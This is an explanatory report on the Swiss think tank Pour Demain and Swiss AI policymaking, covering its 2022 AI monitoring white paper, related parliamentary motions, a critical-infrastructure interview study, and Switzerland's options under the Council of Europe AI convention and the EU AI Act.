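# Pour Demain and Swiss AI policy

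## Pour Demain and how Switzerland makes AI policy

Pour Demain is a think tank that works on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, biosecurity and international cooperation. It began as a Swiss organisation and now also works on European Union policy. In Switzerland it writes proposals for how the state should observe, test and regulate AI, and tries to persuade parliament and the federal administration to adopt them. Switzerland has no general AI law. As late as 2022 the Federal Council, a government of seven members who decide as a body, saw no need for one. Since 2025 federal offices have been preparing a bill to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy.

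### The organisation

Descriptions of Pour Demain vary. Reatch and Pour Demain's *Monitoring artificial intelligence*, a 2022 white paper published with the Swiss scientific think tank Reatch, describes it as "an AI-focused think tank". RegHorizon's *David Marti*, an undated profile that may be later than the other sources, describes it as "a Swiss think tank". By September 2024, Pour Demain was recruiting as "a European think-tank" in its *Operations Lead* (2024), a label that fits its offices in Berlin, Brussels and Bern. Its EU work includes policy for general-purpose AI, which Jimmy Farrell co-leads. He previously worked on the EU AI Act at a European Parliament committee's secretariat, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*. Pour Demain also co-wrote a biosecurity briefing, Centre for Future Generations' *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*.

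None of these profiles and notices includes a founder's name or founding year. Pour Demain was working on Swiss AI policy by the summer of 2022, when it ran a workshop with members of parliament.

David Marti leads Pour Demain's AI work. Weblaw's *David Marti*, a profile with publications up to July 2024, gives his title as AI Policy Lead and his background as physics, data science and technology policy. He worked inside the administration, at the Federal Office for the Environment, before he began lobbying it. He has no professional connection to Min Li Marti, a Social Democratic member of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, who has also put forward AI proposals.

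The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends a $70,000 grant to Pour Demain for general support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund advises donors on grants, many of them for work on AI risk. Its evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and the fund turns those estimates into recommended sums. All three panels of human evaluators recommended zero for Pour Demain. The $70,000 recommendation came entirely from a simulated evaluator that averages the valuations of all twelve human evaluators.

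That was less than half a percent of the $19 million recommended in the round, and the fund warned that some recommended grants might fall through. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list Pour Demain. Pour Demain has three offices and must have had other income, since $70,000 would not cover one median Swiss salary for a year. The $70,000 entry links it to a donor who supports many AI safety groups, but does not show who pays for most of its work or how much of the money goes to Switzerland.

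### From mandate to law

A Swiss federal law usually starts with a mandate from the Federal Council, which instructs a department to draft a bill by a set deadline. On 12 February 2025, the Council told the Federal Department of Justice and Police to draft a bill implementing the AI convention, working with the departments responsible for communications and foreign affairs. The original deadline for the draft was the end of 2026.

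Specialised offices within the departments draft Switzerland's AI measures. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* sets out who does what. The Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) drafts the AI bill. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) prepares measures without legal force, such as industry solutions and voluntary commitments, and the Directorate of International Law deals with international AI rules. The Chancellery looks after the administration's own use of AI. An outside group would therefore approach the FOJ if it wants a legal duty, or OFCOM if it wants a voluntary code.

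The draft then goes to consultation (*Vernehmlassung*). The Federal Council publishes it with an explanatory report and invites the cantons, the parties and the national associations to comment, normally for at least three months. Anyone else may comment too. The replies do not bind the government, but it has good reason to read them, because a group that dislikes the draft may later try to defeat the finished law in a popular vote.

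After revising the draft, the Federal Council sends parliament a message (*Botschaft*), which contains the bill and the reasons for each provision. A committee in each chamber examines it first and may hear experts. The 200-member National Council and the 46-member Council of States, which represents the cantons, must then pass the same text. If their versions differ, the bill goes back and forth between them. If they still disagree after three rounds of debate in each chamber, a joint conference looks for a compromise. Each chamber then holds a final vote.

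Opponents can still force a popular vote on the law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its official publication. Eight cantons can also demand a vote, and the voters decide by simple majority. The same optional referendum applies to treaties that Switzerland can carry out only by passing federal laws, so the AI convention could also be put to a vote. A change to the constitution goes to a vote automatically and needs a majority of both the voters and the cantons.

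This process is slow. The government opened the consultation on its revised Data Protection Act in December 2016 and sent its message to parliament in September 2017. Parliament passed the law in September 2020, and it took effect in September 2023. The Federal Council can act more quickly by issuing an ordinance, which fills in the details of an existing law. An ordinance needs no vote in parliament and no referendum can stop it, but it has to stay within the law's limits.

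### What parliament can compel

Members of parliament can also push the government to act. Their strongest tool, short of drafting a law themselves, is the motion, which instructs the Federal Council to propose a law or take a measure. A motion is binding only if both chambers adopt it, and it lapses if the first chamber to receive it does not decide within two years.

*KI in der Gesellschaft und der Verwaltung*, a set of slides by Min Li Marti with entries up to March 2023, lists AI-related business in parliament and how far each item had got. Two motions on the list date from 16 December 2021. Marionna Schlatter of the Greens wanted a public register of the algorithmic decision systems used by the federal administration, with each system's purpose, workings and manufacturer. Lars Guggisberg of the Swiss People's Party wanted a legal basis for seed funding of digital flagship projects. By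 March 2023, Guggisberg's motion had moved on to the second chamber, while the first chamber had not yet debated Schlatter's.

A postulate imposes less on the government and is easier to pass, since it needs the approval of only one chamber. It requires the Federal Council to examine whether a law or measure is needed and to report back, but the government remains free to conclude that nothing needs to change. In December 2021, Min Li Marti filed a postulate for a report on where automated decision systems might need regulation, covering discrimination, liability and the possible creation of a national ethics commission. It too was still pending in March 2023. By then, a postulate on autonomous weapons, which the National Council's security policy committee had filed in January 2021, had won approval.

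An interpellation only obliges the Federal Council to answer, usually by the next session, and the chamber does not vote on the substance. In March 2021 François Pointet of the Green Liberals used one to ask which state processes relied on AI and whether the government would regularly publish a list of its systems. By September 2022 a list of AI projects in the administration existed, and Min Li Marti was asking when it would be complete. The sequence alone does not show that Pointet's question led to the list. Most claims of influence in this field have the same problem, including any made for Pour Demain.

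A think tank cannot file any of these itself. It can brief a member of parliament who might, and this is probably its best opening before a draft exists, since one interested member is enough to get a text onto the agenda. During the 2022 summer session, Pour Demain and Reatch reached a broader group through a workshop on AI monitoring, in which the state regularly measures where AI is used and with what effects. The workshop brought together members of the National Council, civil servants, researchers and business representatives. Pour Demain and Reatch also argued that administrative bodies already had legal mandates broad enough for pilot projects, and that only wider monitoring might need new legislation. If so, a willing federal office could start without waiting for parliament.

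Publications are another way to influence policy. David Marti's list in Weblaw includes a 2022 opinion piece in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a leading Swiss daily, and a 2024 article on the AI convention in a journal for technology lawyers. The opinion piece reaches politicians and the public, while the article reaches people likely to advise on a draft. Once the consultation opens, a small group can submit comments on the same terms as a large association, but an association with members and a campaign budget can also threaten a referendum. A think tank like Pour Demain has to rely on its arguments and on finding allies early.

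### The terms of the debate

Much of the Swiss debate is about whether to regulate AI sector by sector or across sectors. Sector-specific regulation adds AI rules to the existing law of each field. Swiss road traffic law, for example, has set conditions for automated driving since March 2025. Cross-sector regulation applies the same rules in many fields, as the EU AI Act does for AI systems across the EU market. The distinction is not entirely clean, because some Swiss law already applies across sectors without being about AI. The Data Protection Act, for example, covers both hospital and bank software if it processes personal data.

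In March 2023, members of three parties raised questions in parliament about AI law. Niklaus Gugger of the Evangelical People's Party asked what law governed AI in health care, and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens asked the same about energy. Marcel Dobler of the Liberals filed a postulate on gaps in the law on AI as a whole.

A general-purpose AI model is harder to assign to one sector because it can do many tasks and companies can build it into many products. The same language model may summarise medical notes in a clinic and draft letters for an insurer. A flaw in the model can affect several sectors at once, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. Jörg Mäder of the Green Liberals raised the subject in parliament on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He asked how general-purpose systems would affect the state, society and schools,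 and whether the Federal Council should give them special attention in the Council of Europe's negotiations.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023 but no longer is. Laws that single out frontier models need a measurable threshold, which becomes outdated as models improve.

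An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and advises the government on what it finds. Britain set one up in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. An institute can test models without having the power to keep them off the market, and a country can create one without first passing a general AI law.

### The Swiss position before 2022

The Federal Council's early statements on AI were cautious and avoided predictions. In 2016, it said that experts disagreed about when breakthroughs would come and that the opportunities and risks could hardly be foreseen. Min Li Marti quotes this passage on a slide headed with a question in French about whether to govern is to foresee.

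In December 2019, a working group drawn from several federal departments and led by the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation produced a fuller assessment, *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Challenges of Artificial Intelligence"). The group expected AI to change society profoundly, a conclusion that Reatch and Pour Demain later cited in support of monitoring. It considered existing law broadly adequate and saw a need for clarification only in particular fields. Swiss statutes mostly avoid naming particular technologies, so duties to compensate for damage and not to discriminate still apply when a program is involved. The two findings are compatible, but the law's adequacy depends on someone noticing when an old rule stops working in a new case, and in 2019 no federal body had the task of watching for that across the economy.

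In November 2020 the Federal Council adopted seven guidelines on AI. The first puts people at the centre. Others call for transparent and explainable systems, clear responsibility and safety, and one commits the administration to creating good conditions for developing and applying AI. The last two concern Switzerland's part in shaping AI governance and the inclusion of everyone affected, at home and abroad. The guidelines are principles for officials to follow, and a citizen who receives a decision from an opaque system cannot use them as grounds to sue.

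The guidelines were also narrow in scope. In December 2022 Meret Schneider of the Greens asked in an interpellation whether private companies followed similar principles. The Federal Council replied that it could not judge, because the guidelines and a planned code of conduct for data science were addressed solely to the federal administration. The guidelines did not cover the cantons either, which run much of Swiss policing, schooling and health care. The canton of Zurich had obtained its own study in 2021 on the legal problems of using AI in its administration. The main problems included procedural guarantees, discrimination, data protection and transparency.

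Federal activity by 2022 was also limited to the administration. OFCOM monitored how the administration applied the guidelines, and a new Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence, under the Federal Statistical Office, worked on terminology and on the administration's own AI applications. Reatch and Pour Demain objected that most of the Swiss AI landscape lay outside the administration. The Federal Council held that year that no new general legal framework was necessary "at present" ("derzeit"), and that Switzerland should help shape the rules being discussed at the Council of Europe.

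## 2022 and 2023: the proposal for AI monitoring and the study of critical infrastructure

By 2022 the federal administration kept a list of its own AI projects, but it had no comparable overview of AI in hospitals, power companies or recruitment. Reatch and Pour Demain wanted the state to start monitoring AI in these areas. In their white paper, they point out that nobody knew how error-prone AI systems in the power supply were, or when a program rather than a person was screening job applications. They proposed finding out first what was in use, so that parliament and the government would have some evidence when they later decided on rules. The white paper itself proposes no new rules for AI.

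### The white paper

Pour Demain organised the workshop behind the white paper with the Franxini Project, which Reatch set up to bring researchers and politicians into direct contact. The participants discussed when AI monitoring is necessary and who should do which part of it. David Marti and Franxini Project co-head Luca Schaufelberger then wrote up a concept as lead authors. They credit the participants, whom they do not name, with suggesting its two pilot projects. All the listed authors belong to the two organisations, and it is unclear whether any official or politician at the workshop supported the finished text.

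The concept gives monitoring four goals:

- to identify opportunities, including fields where AI would serve the public but hardly anyone uses it
- to classify the risks of systems in use or about to enter use, including risks to privacy and equal treatment
- to make visible where people deal with AI, often without knowing it
- to give the public and the government current information for weighing costs against benefits.

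The search for opportunities has little to do with safety, but it gives companies a reason to want monitoring. The white paper tells them that monitoring would generate demand for their products.

One of the two pilots would look at critical infrastructure, meaning services such as hospitals and electricity whose failure would severely affect the population. The other, which the white paper calls meta-monitoring, would work out what to monitor next and how. Its team would draw up criteria for choosing subjects and apply them to candidates such as self-driving cars, surveillance systems, social media and weapons. It would focus especially on neglected subjects such as AI at energy suppliers, which hardly anyone discussed even though people already argued about algorithms on social media. The team would also compare methods, including surveys of IT managers, media searches, automated collection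 of information from websites and possibly scans of computer networks.

The administration would commission and control the projects, and universities would do most of the work. Reatch and Pour Demain argue that federal or cantonal control would make the results suit policymakers' needs, help officials learn about the technology, and keep the state from becoming dependent on outsiders. The core data would stay with the federal government. Companies would be studied, but their exposure would be limited because the monitoring would cover products on the market and seek no more information than an ordinary customer could expect.

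The white paper allows an exception for meta-monitoring. A university institute, a consultancy or a non-governmental organisation could start this work without the state, then persuade the administration with good results. As a non-governmental organisation, Pour Demain could have taken on the work itself.

### What the hospital pilot would have measured

The white paper works through one case, image recognition in Swiss hospitals. The Federal Office of Public Health or the conference of cantonal health directors would commission a study. An existing team in the administration or a university group such as the ETH AI Center in Zurich would carry it out. The researchers would take samples to estimate how often hospitals use image recognition. They could draw on publications, patents and announcements by hospitals, companies and universities, or survey the hospitals. An outside evaluator could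 check afterwards whether the project had succeeded.

The choice between those sources matters more than the white paper suggests. Publications and patents record research, which is a poor guide to routine use. A university hospital that tests a prototype may publish several papers about it, while a regional hospital that buys a finished product has no reason to publish anything. A survey would measure routine use more accurately, provided that the respondent knows which of the hospital's machines contain AI. The respondent may not know this when a manufacturer builds image recognition into a scanner's software.

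The federal sources that Reatch and Pour Demain recommend for pilots in general would help even less here. One is the list of AI systems in the federal administration, but the federal administration does not run the country's hospitals. Another is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) count of cyber incidents, which does not include errors such as a program overlooking a tumour.

Suppose the survey went well and 60 out of 100 randomly chosen hospitals reported using image recognition. The true share would then probably lie within about ten percentage points of 60 percent. The Federal Office of Public Health could use that figure to decide whether to examine the field more closely. The white paper proposes roughly this approach, in which the researchers would gather further information or sample a different system depending on the result. To judge whether the software was safe, the office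 would also need to know how many tumours the programs missed, how many false alarms they raised, and how radiologists did on the same images.

Hospitals could supply such figures by comparing a program's findings with later diagnoses, without any privileged access to the manufacturer. But the worked example contains no such step. The example would serve transparency, and perhaps the search for opportunities, but would leave the classification of risks to a later project. This is a defensible start, since there is little point in measuring the errors of a system that almost nobody uses. But it falls well short of the promise in the white paper's summary that monitoring will detect the security risks of AI applications.

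### Three admitted difficulties

Reatch and Pour Demain concede that Switzerland had no clear definition of AI and that AI is often hard to separate from other automation in practice. They propose describing the applications under study in advance and borrowing a definition from the OECD or the EU. This works for a pilot, because researchers can say what counts as image recognition in a hospital without settling what AI is. A long-term programme would have more trouble, because it has to count the same thing every year. The EU was still negotiating its definition in 2022, and the OECD revised its own in November 2023, so a recorded rise in the number of AI systems could reflect a change in the definition.

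The second difficulty is the political question of whether the state should single out one technology, since an office that watches only AI may miss something important elsewhere. Reatch and Pour Demain reply that scientists and two Swiss foresight bodies expect AI to change society radically, and that global investment in it had grown exponentially for ten years. They add that a specialised programme can deliver better results than a general one and need not replace it. Few people disputed that AI matters, so the case for a specialised programme depends on this last claim. The white paper offers no comparison to support it, but it is plausible, because someone who surveys hospitals about image recognition needs to know which questions to ask.

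The third difficulty is the legal basis. The white paper relies on existing mandates for the pilots. These are probably enough for a study based on public documents and voluntary questionnaires. But nobody has to answer a voluntary questionnaire, and hospitals with something to hide, or with no overview of their own systems, are the most likely not to reply. If the pilots had run into that problem, the government would have needed a reporting duty, which would have required the slow legislative process that the pilots were meant to avoid.

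### The monitoring motion

The idea reached parliament before the workshop took place. On 17 March 2022 Meret Schneider of the Greens filed motion 22.3298, which would have instructed the Federal Council to provide capacity to monitor and anticipate progress in AI. *Parlamentarische Vorstösse in Kategorie IV* (Bundesversammlung, 2024), a parliamentary agenda paper, contains the motion and the government's reply. Schneider argued that Switzerland risked falling behind and merely reacting. She gave a power cut caused by a faulty algorithm as an example of an accident that monitoring could make less likely. She also praised the Swiss habit of not rushing into regulation and presented early detection as its necessary complement. Monitoring would cost a few hundred thousand francs a year, perhaps enough for two or three posts.

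In the motion, Schneider wanted the federal government to keep a strong leading role even where outsiders did the work, and gave the same three reasons, in the same order, that Reatch and Pour Demain later gave in their white paper. *Monitoring von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)*, the German version of the white paper, also shares some of the motion's exact wording, including the examples in brackets. The two passages are too similar to have been written independently. Either the white paper took the passage from the motion, or Pour Demain or someone close to it helped draft the motion, or both texts draw on an earlier one. The motion names neither Pour Demain nor Reatch, and no public document shows who wrote the passage first, but the dates rule out the workshop as its origin.

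The Federal Council recommended rejecting the proposal because, it said, the work was already under way. Its digital strategy provided for monitoring new technologies, and the Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence covered the AI part. The Federal Statistical Office was training officials in data science and AI. The communications department was reviewing how the administration applied the 2020 guidelines and would clarify by the end of 2022 whether online platforms needed regulation. OFCOM led a forum where industry, civil society and researchers discussed AI.

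The Federal Council concluded in its reply that these measures secure "ein Monitoring des Einsatzes von KI durch den Bund". The German can mean either monitoring by the federal government of the use of AI, or monitoring of the federal government's own use of AI. Most of the listed measures fit the second, narrower meaning. Schneider had asked for the broader kind of monitoring and for forecasts, on which the reply contains nothing specific. The Federal Council later weakened its case by admitting that it could not judge private companies' principles, since a government monitoring AI across the economy would have had at least a partial answer.

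By February 2024, the National Council had still not voted on the motion, so parliament never instructed the government to set up AI monitoring in 2022 or 2023. Gerhard Andrey, also of the Greens, had taken over the motion and was maintaining it against the government's recommendation, but its two-year limit was due to run out in March.

The English white paper reports that "the first motions" for monitoring reached the National Council in the first half of 2022. The German text uses *Vorstösse*, a word for parliamentary requests of every kind, which fits the record better. Min Li Marti's slides list one motion from those months, Schneider's, and one interpellation on the same subject, number 22.3811. Schneider filed the interpellation on 17 June 2022, in the same session as the workshop, and asked how the government could monitor AI outside its own administration where people's welfare was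 directly at stake, giving medical diagnosis and power cuts as examples. Schneider also asked whether the NCSC could do more to monitor AI incidents, and whether the federal office then being formed from it might get an AI section. The white paper also mentions health, electricity and the NCSC. This overlap suggests contact between Schneider and the workshop's organisers, but nothing on record confirms it.

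In September 2022, Min Li Marti took up the narrower kind of monitoring in written question 22.1051. She asked how much the administration spent on AI, how the competence network planned to keep track of such a decentralised administration, and whether the public list would eventually include each system's origin, workings and risks. The government had answered both her question and Schneider's interpellation by March 2023.

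Pour Demain meanwhile took its case to a wider public through an article by David Marti and Schaufelberger in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. It appeared on 14 November 2022, sixteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Weblaw lists it under the title "Die Schweiz braucht mehr Durchblick bei der künstlichen Intelligenz" ("Switzerland needs a clearer view of artificial intelligence").

### The study of energy and health

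In 2023 Tobias Häberli, David Marti, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler wrote a study of AI in Swiss critical infrastructure. For the study, Pour Demain interviewed experts from 38 organisations in energy and health care about their use of AI. According to Pour Demain's summary, *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, both sectors will adopt AI rapidly in the coming years. The hoped-for benefits are more personal health care, less work for medical staff and a more resilient power grid.

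Experts also raised three concerns in the interviews. They were unsure who would be liable when an automated decision went wrong, they worried about how to deploy AI fairly, securely and under control, and they lacked the evaluation schemes and certificates that their industries use for other technologies. The last concern is the most useful for policy because it comes from likely buyers. An engineer at a power company can ask for a certificate with a transformer but has no equivalent for a forecasting program, and must either trust the supplier or test the program in-house. The 2022 white paper had already mentioned that monitoring could help prepare conformity tests and labels, and the interviews show more clearly what purpose these would serve.

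The reliability of the findings depends partly on which 38 organisations were interviewed, but the summary does not name them or explain how Pour Demain chose them. If Pour Demain found them through its own contacts, or if they agreed to talk because they were already interested in AI, they probably used AI more than others in their sectors and were more aware of its problems. Switzerland has around 600 electricity grid operators and more than 250 hospitals, so the interviews covered only a small share of either group.

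Even with a perfect selection of interviewees, interviews could not settle some questions. They can show that people feel unsure about liability, but a lawyer would have to establish whether the law is unclear or whether they do not know it. The same applies to certification, since software that helps to diagnose patients already falls under the rules for medical devices. Nor can interviews measure how often AI systems fail, because experts may not have noticed the failures or may not want to describe them to a think tank. The study was a sensible way to find out what worries the people who run these services, but it could not replace the measurements that the white paper had asked the state to make.

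In March 2023, Niklaus Gugger and Andrey submitted questions about the same two sectors. In his question on health care (number 23.7262), Gugger asked about the accuracy, robustness and explainability of AI systems. In his question on energy (number 23.1011), Andrey asked among other things how the Federal Office of Energy and the electricity regulator kept an up-to-date overview of the AI systems in use and their effects on supply, which is close to the question behind the infrastructure pilot. Neither question mentions Pour Demain, and health and energy are obvious areas of concern, so the overlap does not establish that the organisation prompted either question.

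The Federal Office of Energy later commissioned a study of this kind, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Energieversorgung* (Holles and Fulterer-Burkart, 2025), which examines what AI means for the security of the energy supply. The arrangement resembles the white paper's in that a federal office commissioned outsiders to do the work, but they came from a consultancy, Eraneos, rather than a university. Federal offices routinely commission such reports, and there is no documented link to Pour Demain.

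### General-purpose systems

Under the 2022 monitoring plan, researchers would choose a sector, then one application within it, and count the AI systems there. This method does not suit general-purpose systems, which were the subject of Jörg Mäder's question 22.1074 of December 2022. Mäder named ChatGPT in the title and asked, among other things, how schools should handle permitted and forbidden aids. The government had dealt with the question by March 2023. As with the others, no source connects it to Pour Demain.

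The monitoring proposal faced a practical difficulty. A survey of image recognition in hospitals would find the software that a radiology department had bought, but would miss a doctor who pastes patients' notes into a chatbot that the hospital never bought and may not know about. Meta-monitoring, which was meant to find new subjects and methods, could have covered this use, and a survey of staff would have found some of it. But the white paper's examples, from tumour detection to the screening of job applications, are all programs with a single task.

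## November 2023 to February 2025: the government's overview and the choice of the Council of Europe convention

On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council reopened the question of a general AI law and ordered an overview of the ways Switzerland could regulate AI. The FOJ (Bundesamt für Justiz) gives the reasons in its contribution to the overview, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). The 2019 working group had found existing law sufficient, but companies and authorities had since begun to use AI in many more fields, and the Council of Europe and the EU were writing their own rules.

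### The mandate

The Federal Council (2023) announced the order the same day and gave the communications department until the end of 2024 to carry it out. OFCOM led the work with the Europe Division of the foreign ministry. They had to involve every federal agency responsible for an affected area of law, and about 25 agencies took part through a group that normally coordinates policy on EU digital rules.

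The Council wanted the officials to start from existing Swiss law, pay particular attention to fundamental rights, and identify approaches compatible with both the AI convention and the EU AI Act. Neither text was final at the time. "Compatible" could mean only that a Swiss law did not contradict the AI Act. It could also mean that the law matched the Act closely enough for the EU to accept Swiss safety checks on products, which requires far more legislation.

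The outcome was officially open, but the Federal Council had already announced that it wanted to issue a concrete mandate for a regulatory proposal in 2025. The resulting *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (Federal Office of Communications, 2025) covers only federal law and leaves out education, infrastructure, security and sustainability. It mentions AI safety institutes only in a comparison with other countries, so it gave the Federal Council no basis for deciding whether Switzerland needed one.

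Members of parliament kept filing requests while the officials worked. Barbara Gysi, a Social Democrat, wanted employees to have a stronger say when employers introduce AI (motion 23.4492), and the FOJ took up the motion in its chapter on labour law. Matthias Michel of the Liberals filed a postulate on better conditions for testing and promoting AI (24.3140). The Federal Council promised a separate report on funding by mid-2026. OFCOM cites Marcel Dobler's postulate of March 2023 as evidence of growing calls for legal clarity, along with an appeal against discrimination by AI from a coalition around AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms. OFCOM does not cite the motion for AI monitoring.

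### What the convention requires

Thomas Schneider, the deputy director of Switzerland's OFCOM, chaired the committee that negotiated the AI convention, according to The Swiss Times' *Council of Europe committee gives AI a legal framework*. Fifty-seven countries took part in the negotiations. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September, when the EU, Britain, the United States and seven other states signed. Switzerland did not sign then because it was waiting for its government's overview.

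The convention binds states, which must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and reliability, and give people a way to challenge violations of their rights. States can do this through new or existing domestic laws, administrative measures or other means. eucrim's *Spotlight Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the measures may vary with the severity and probability of harm. A spam filter therefore needs far less attention than a program that helps decide who receives social assistance.

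Public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, fall directly under these provisions. For all other companies, a state must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it must declare how it intends to do so, either by applying the same provisions or by taking other measures. On the FOJ's reading, Switzerland would have to cover private companies only where fundamental rights have an effect between private parties. Such rights mainly protect people against the state, but some also bind private parties. For example, the constitutional right to equal pay for women and men applies to private employers. The FOJ also concluded that self-regulation by companies would not be enough without some action by the state.

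The treaty does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although their other human rights obligations still apply. The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 16, on risk and impact assessment, requires states to ensure that those responsible for an AI system identify its risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, judge how severe and likely they are, and reduce them. The assessment must consider the system's intended use and, where appropriate, the views of people it may affect. It continues throughout the system's life, with monitoring and documentation, and may include tests before first use. States must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the convention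 itself bans none.

Swiss law already requires an impact assessment when processing personal data poses a high risk, but Article 16 is broader. A chatbot that gives voters false information about a ballot could pass a data protection assessment, because the problem has nothing to do with the voters' personal data.

### The EU AI Act by comparison

The EU AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It places duties directly on companies and authorities that supply or use AI systems, and the duties increase with the risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and prepare detailed documentation before they can sell them. Some other systems, including chatbots, carry only transparency duties, and most carry none. The Act also applies to Swiss companies that supply the EU market, and in some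 cases to companies whose systems produce results for use there.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The convention covers the whole life of an AI system but has no separate duties for models and no computing threshold.

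### The analyses behind the overview

The FOJ compared Swiss law with the convention article by article. It found the existing rules on democratic processes and public consultation adequate, but those on transparency, safe innovation, legal remedies and procedural safeguards insufficient. Switzerland had no general equivalent for two obligations, the risk and impact assessment in Article 16 and a body to oversee compliance. Outside the convention, the FOJ thought liability and criminal law could mostly handle AI. It saw more uncertainty in copyright, where lawyers disagree about whether training a model on protected works requires permission.

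For the sectoral analysis, OFCOM asked 66 federal agencies in spring 2024 what AI rules they had or were planning, and 41 replied. Most of them said a purely sectoral approach was not enough, and 80 percent thought an overarching one "does not seem out of place". Their reasons were practical. Separate rules could contradict each other, some sectors would get theirs much later than others, and each agency would need its own AI experts. The quoted wording is lukewarm, though, and the 25 agencies that did not reply may have been less interested in regulation.

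The comparison of 20 countries produced no obvious model to follow. Britain and Israel preferred sectoral rules, while Brazil, Canada and South Korea were working on general laws. Japan and Singapore relied on voluntary guidelines for companies. The comparison stopped in autumn 2024, so it was partly out of date when it appeared in February 2025. Canada's bill had lapsed in January, and President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

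The economic analysis had the least evidence behind it. The Federal Office of Communications found no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few companies answered its questionnaire about the effects of the EU AI Act. The monitoring that Reatch and Pour Demain had proposed in 2022 could have shown officials which sectors used AI and therefore which companies to ask, though it would not have measured the whole market.

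The officials knew more about trade. A mutual recognition agreement lets Swiss bodies certify products such as lifts and machinery for sale in the EU. It covers 20 product sectors and about two thirds of trade in industrial products between Switzerland and the EU. Twelve of the sectors include products that fall under the AI Act if they contain AI. Once the Act's requirements for these products applied, which was then scheduled for August 2027, a Swiss manufacturer whose lifts had an AI safety component would need a second assessment in the EU. An extension of the agreement to AI could not take effect before 2028, and it depended on a wider settlement between Switzerland and the EU. Makers of medical devices had already lost mutual recognition in 2021 because of the dispute over that settlement.

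### The three options

OFCOM and the foreign ministry set out three approaches, each of which includes the one before it.

- **Continue sector by sector.** Switzerland would not ratify the AI convention, and nobody would coordinate the work beyond the usual consultation between offices.
- **Ratify the AI convention.** Sectoral work would continue, with some general rules on matters such as transparency, impact assessment and oversight. A minimum version would ask more of the state than of companies, while a more extensive version would place similar duties on both.
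- **Ratify the convention and follow the EU AI Act.** Switzerland would also adopt product rules with the Act's risk categories, probably in a separate law.

The officials made no formal recommendation, but they concluded that continuing sector by sector would make it difficult to meet the government's three objectives of strengthening innovation, protecting fundamental rights and increasing public trust. Following the AI Act would impose many new duties on companies that sell only in Switzerland, and exporters would benefit only if the EU also extended the mutual recognition agreement. The overview gives no Swiss cost estimate for any option. For the AI Act, it cites an EU estimate that compliance could cost up to 4 or 5 percent of investment in high-risk systems, with a further 2 to 5 percent for checking compliance.

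### One model under each option

Suppose a Swiss company releases a general-purpose language model. A cantonal office uses it to recommend who should receive subsidised health insurance, and a private employer uses it to rank job applicants. A staff member makes the final decision in both cases.

If Switzerland kept regulating AI sector by sector, the cantonal office would remain bound by the constitution's ban on discrimination and by the canton's own procedural and data protection law. Ratifying the convention would add duties to assess the system's effects on applicants' rights and to give applicants effective ways to challenge a decision. The canton would have to add these duties to its own law where they were missing, but the federal analysis had not examined where cantonal law lacked them. Under rules modelled on the AI Act, the system would probably count as high-risk because it helps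 decide who receives public benefits. The office would then have to supervise it, keep records and assess its effects on fundamental rights.

The employer has fewer duties under current law. The Data Protection Act requires companies to tell people about important decisions made by a machine alone, but having a human make the final decision can be enough to avoid that duty. Even in the minimum version of the convention option, OFCOM suggests extending the duty to partly automated decisions, so applicants would learn that a model had ranked them. It is unclear whether the employer would also have to carry out an impact assessment, since the minimum version would require one only from "a limited circle of private actors". The more extensive version would widen that circle, and could add a public register of private systems and an authority with power to impose penalties. The AI Act treats recruitment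 software as high-risk, and an employer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool may take on the heavier duties of a supplier.

The developer is the hardest to regulate through sectoral rules. Ratifying the convention would allow Switzerland to impose duties on the developer but would not clearly require it to. Fundamental rights apply between private parties mainly when someone uses the model on a person, as the employer does. Only rules like those in the AI Act would clearly cover the developer, and only if Switzerland copied the provisions on general-purpose models. OFCOM does not discuss these provisions in its description of that option. A developer that offered its model in the EU would have to follow them anyway.

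This matters if the model has a flaw, such as ranking applicants with foreign surnames lower. Under the convention, every employer and office might have to find the flaw separately, and none of them could retrain the model. The developer could test for it once and correct it for everyone.

### Pour Demain's analysis and its part in the process

David Marti took up this problem seven weeks after the convention's adoption in *Die KI-Konvention des Europarats*, an article for the legal journal *Jusletter IT*. Marti (2024) argues that the law must hold technology companies accountable at the beginning of the AI value chain, where they develop the technology others build on. He also points to unsolved technical problems in putting the convention's principles into practice. Transparency is one example, since a law can require a company to explain why a model produced a particular answer, but even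 the model's developer often has no reliable way to do so.

Marti's demand for accountability goes further than both the convention and Pour Demain's 2022 monitoring proposal. His point is stronger for defects in the model itself than for harm that depends on the setting, because a developer cannot foresee every office that will use its model or every decision it will influence. The convention deals better with harm that depends on the setting because it requires an assessment of the actual use.

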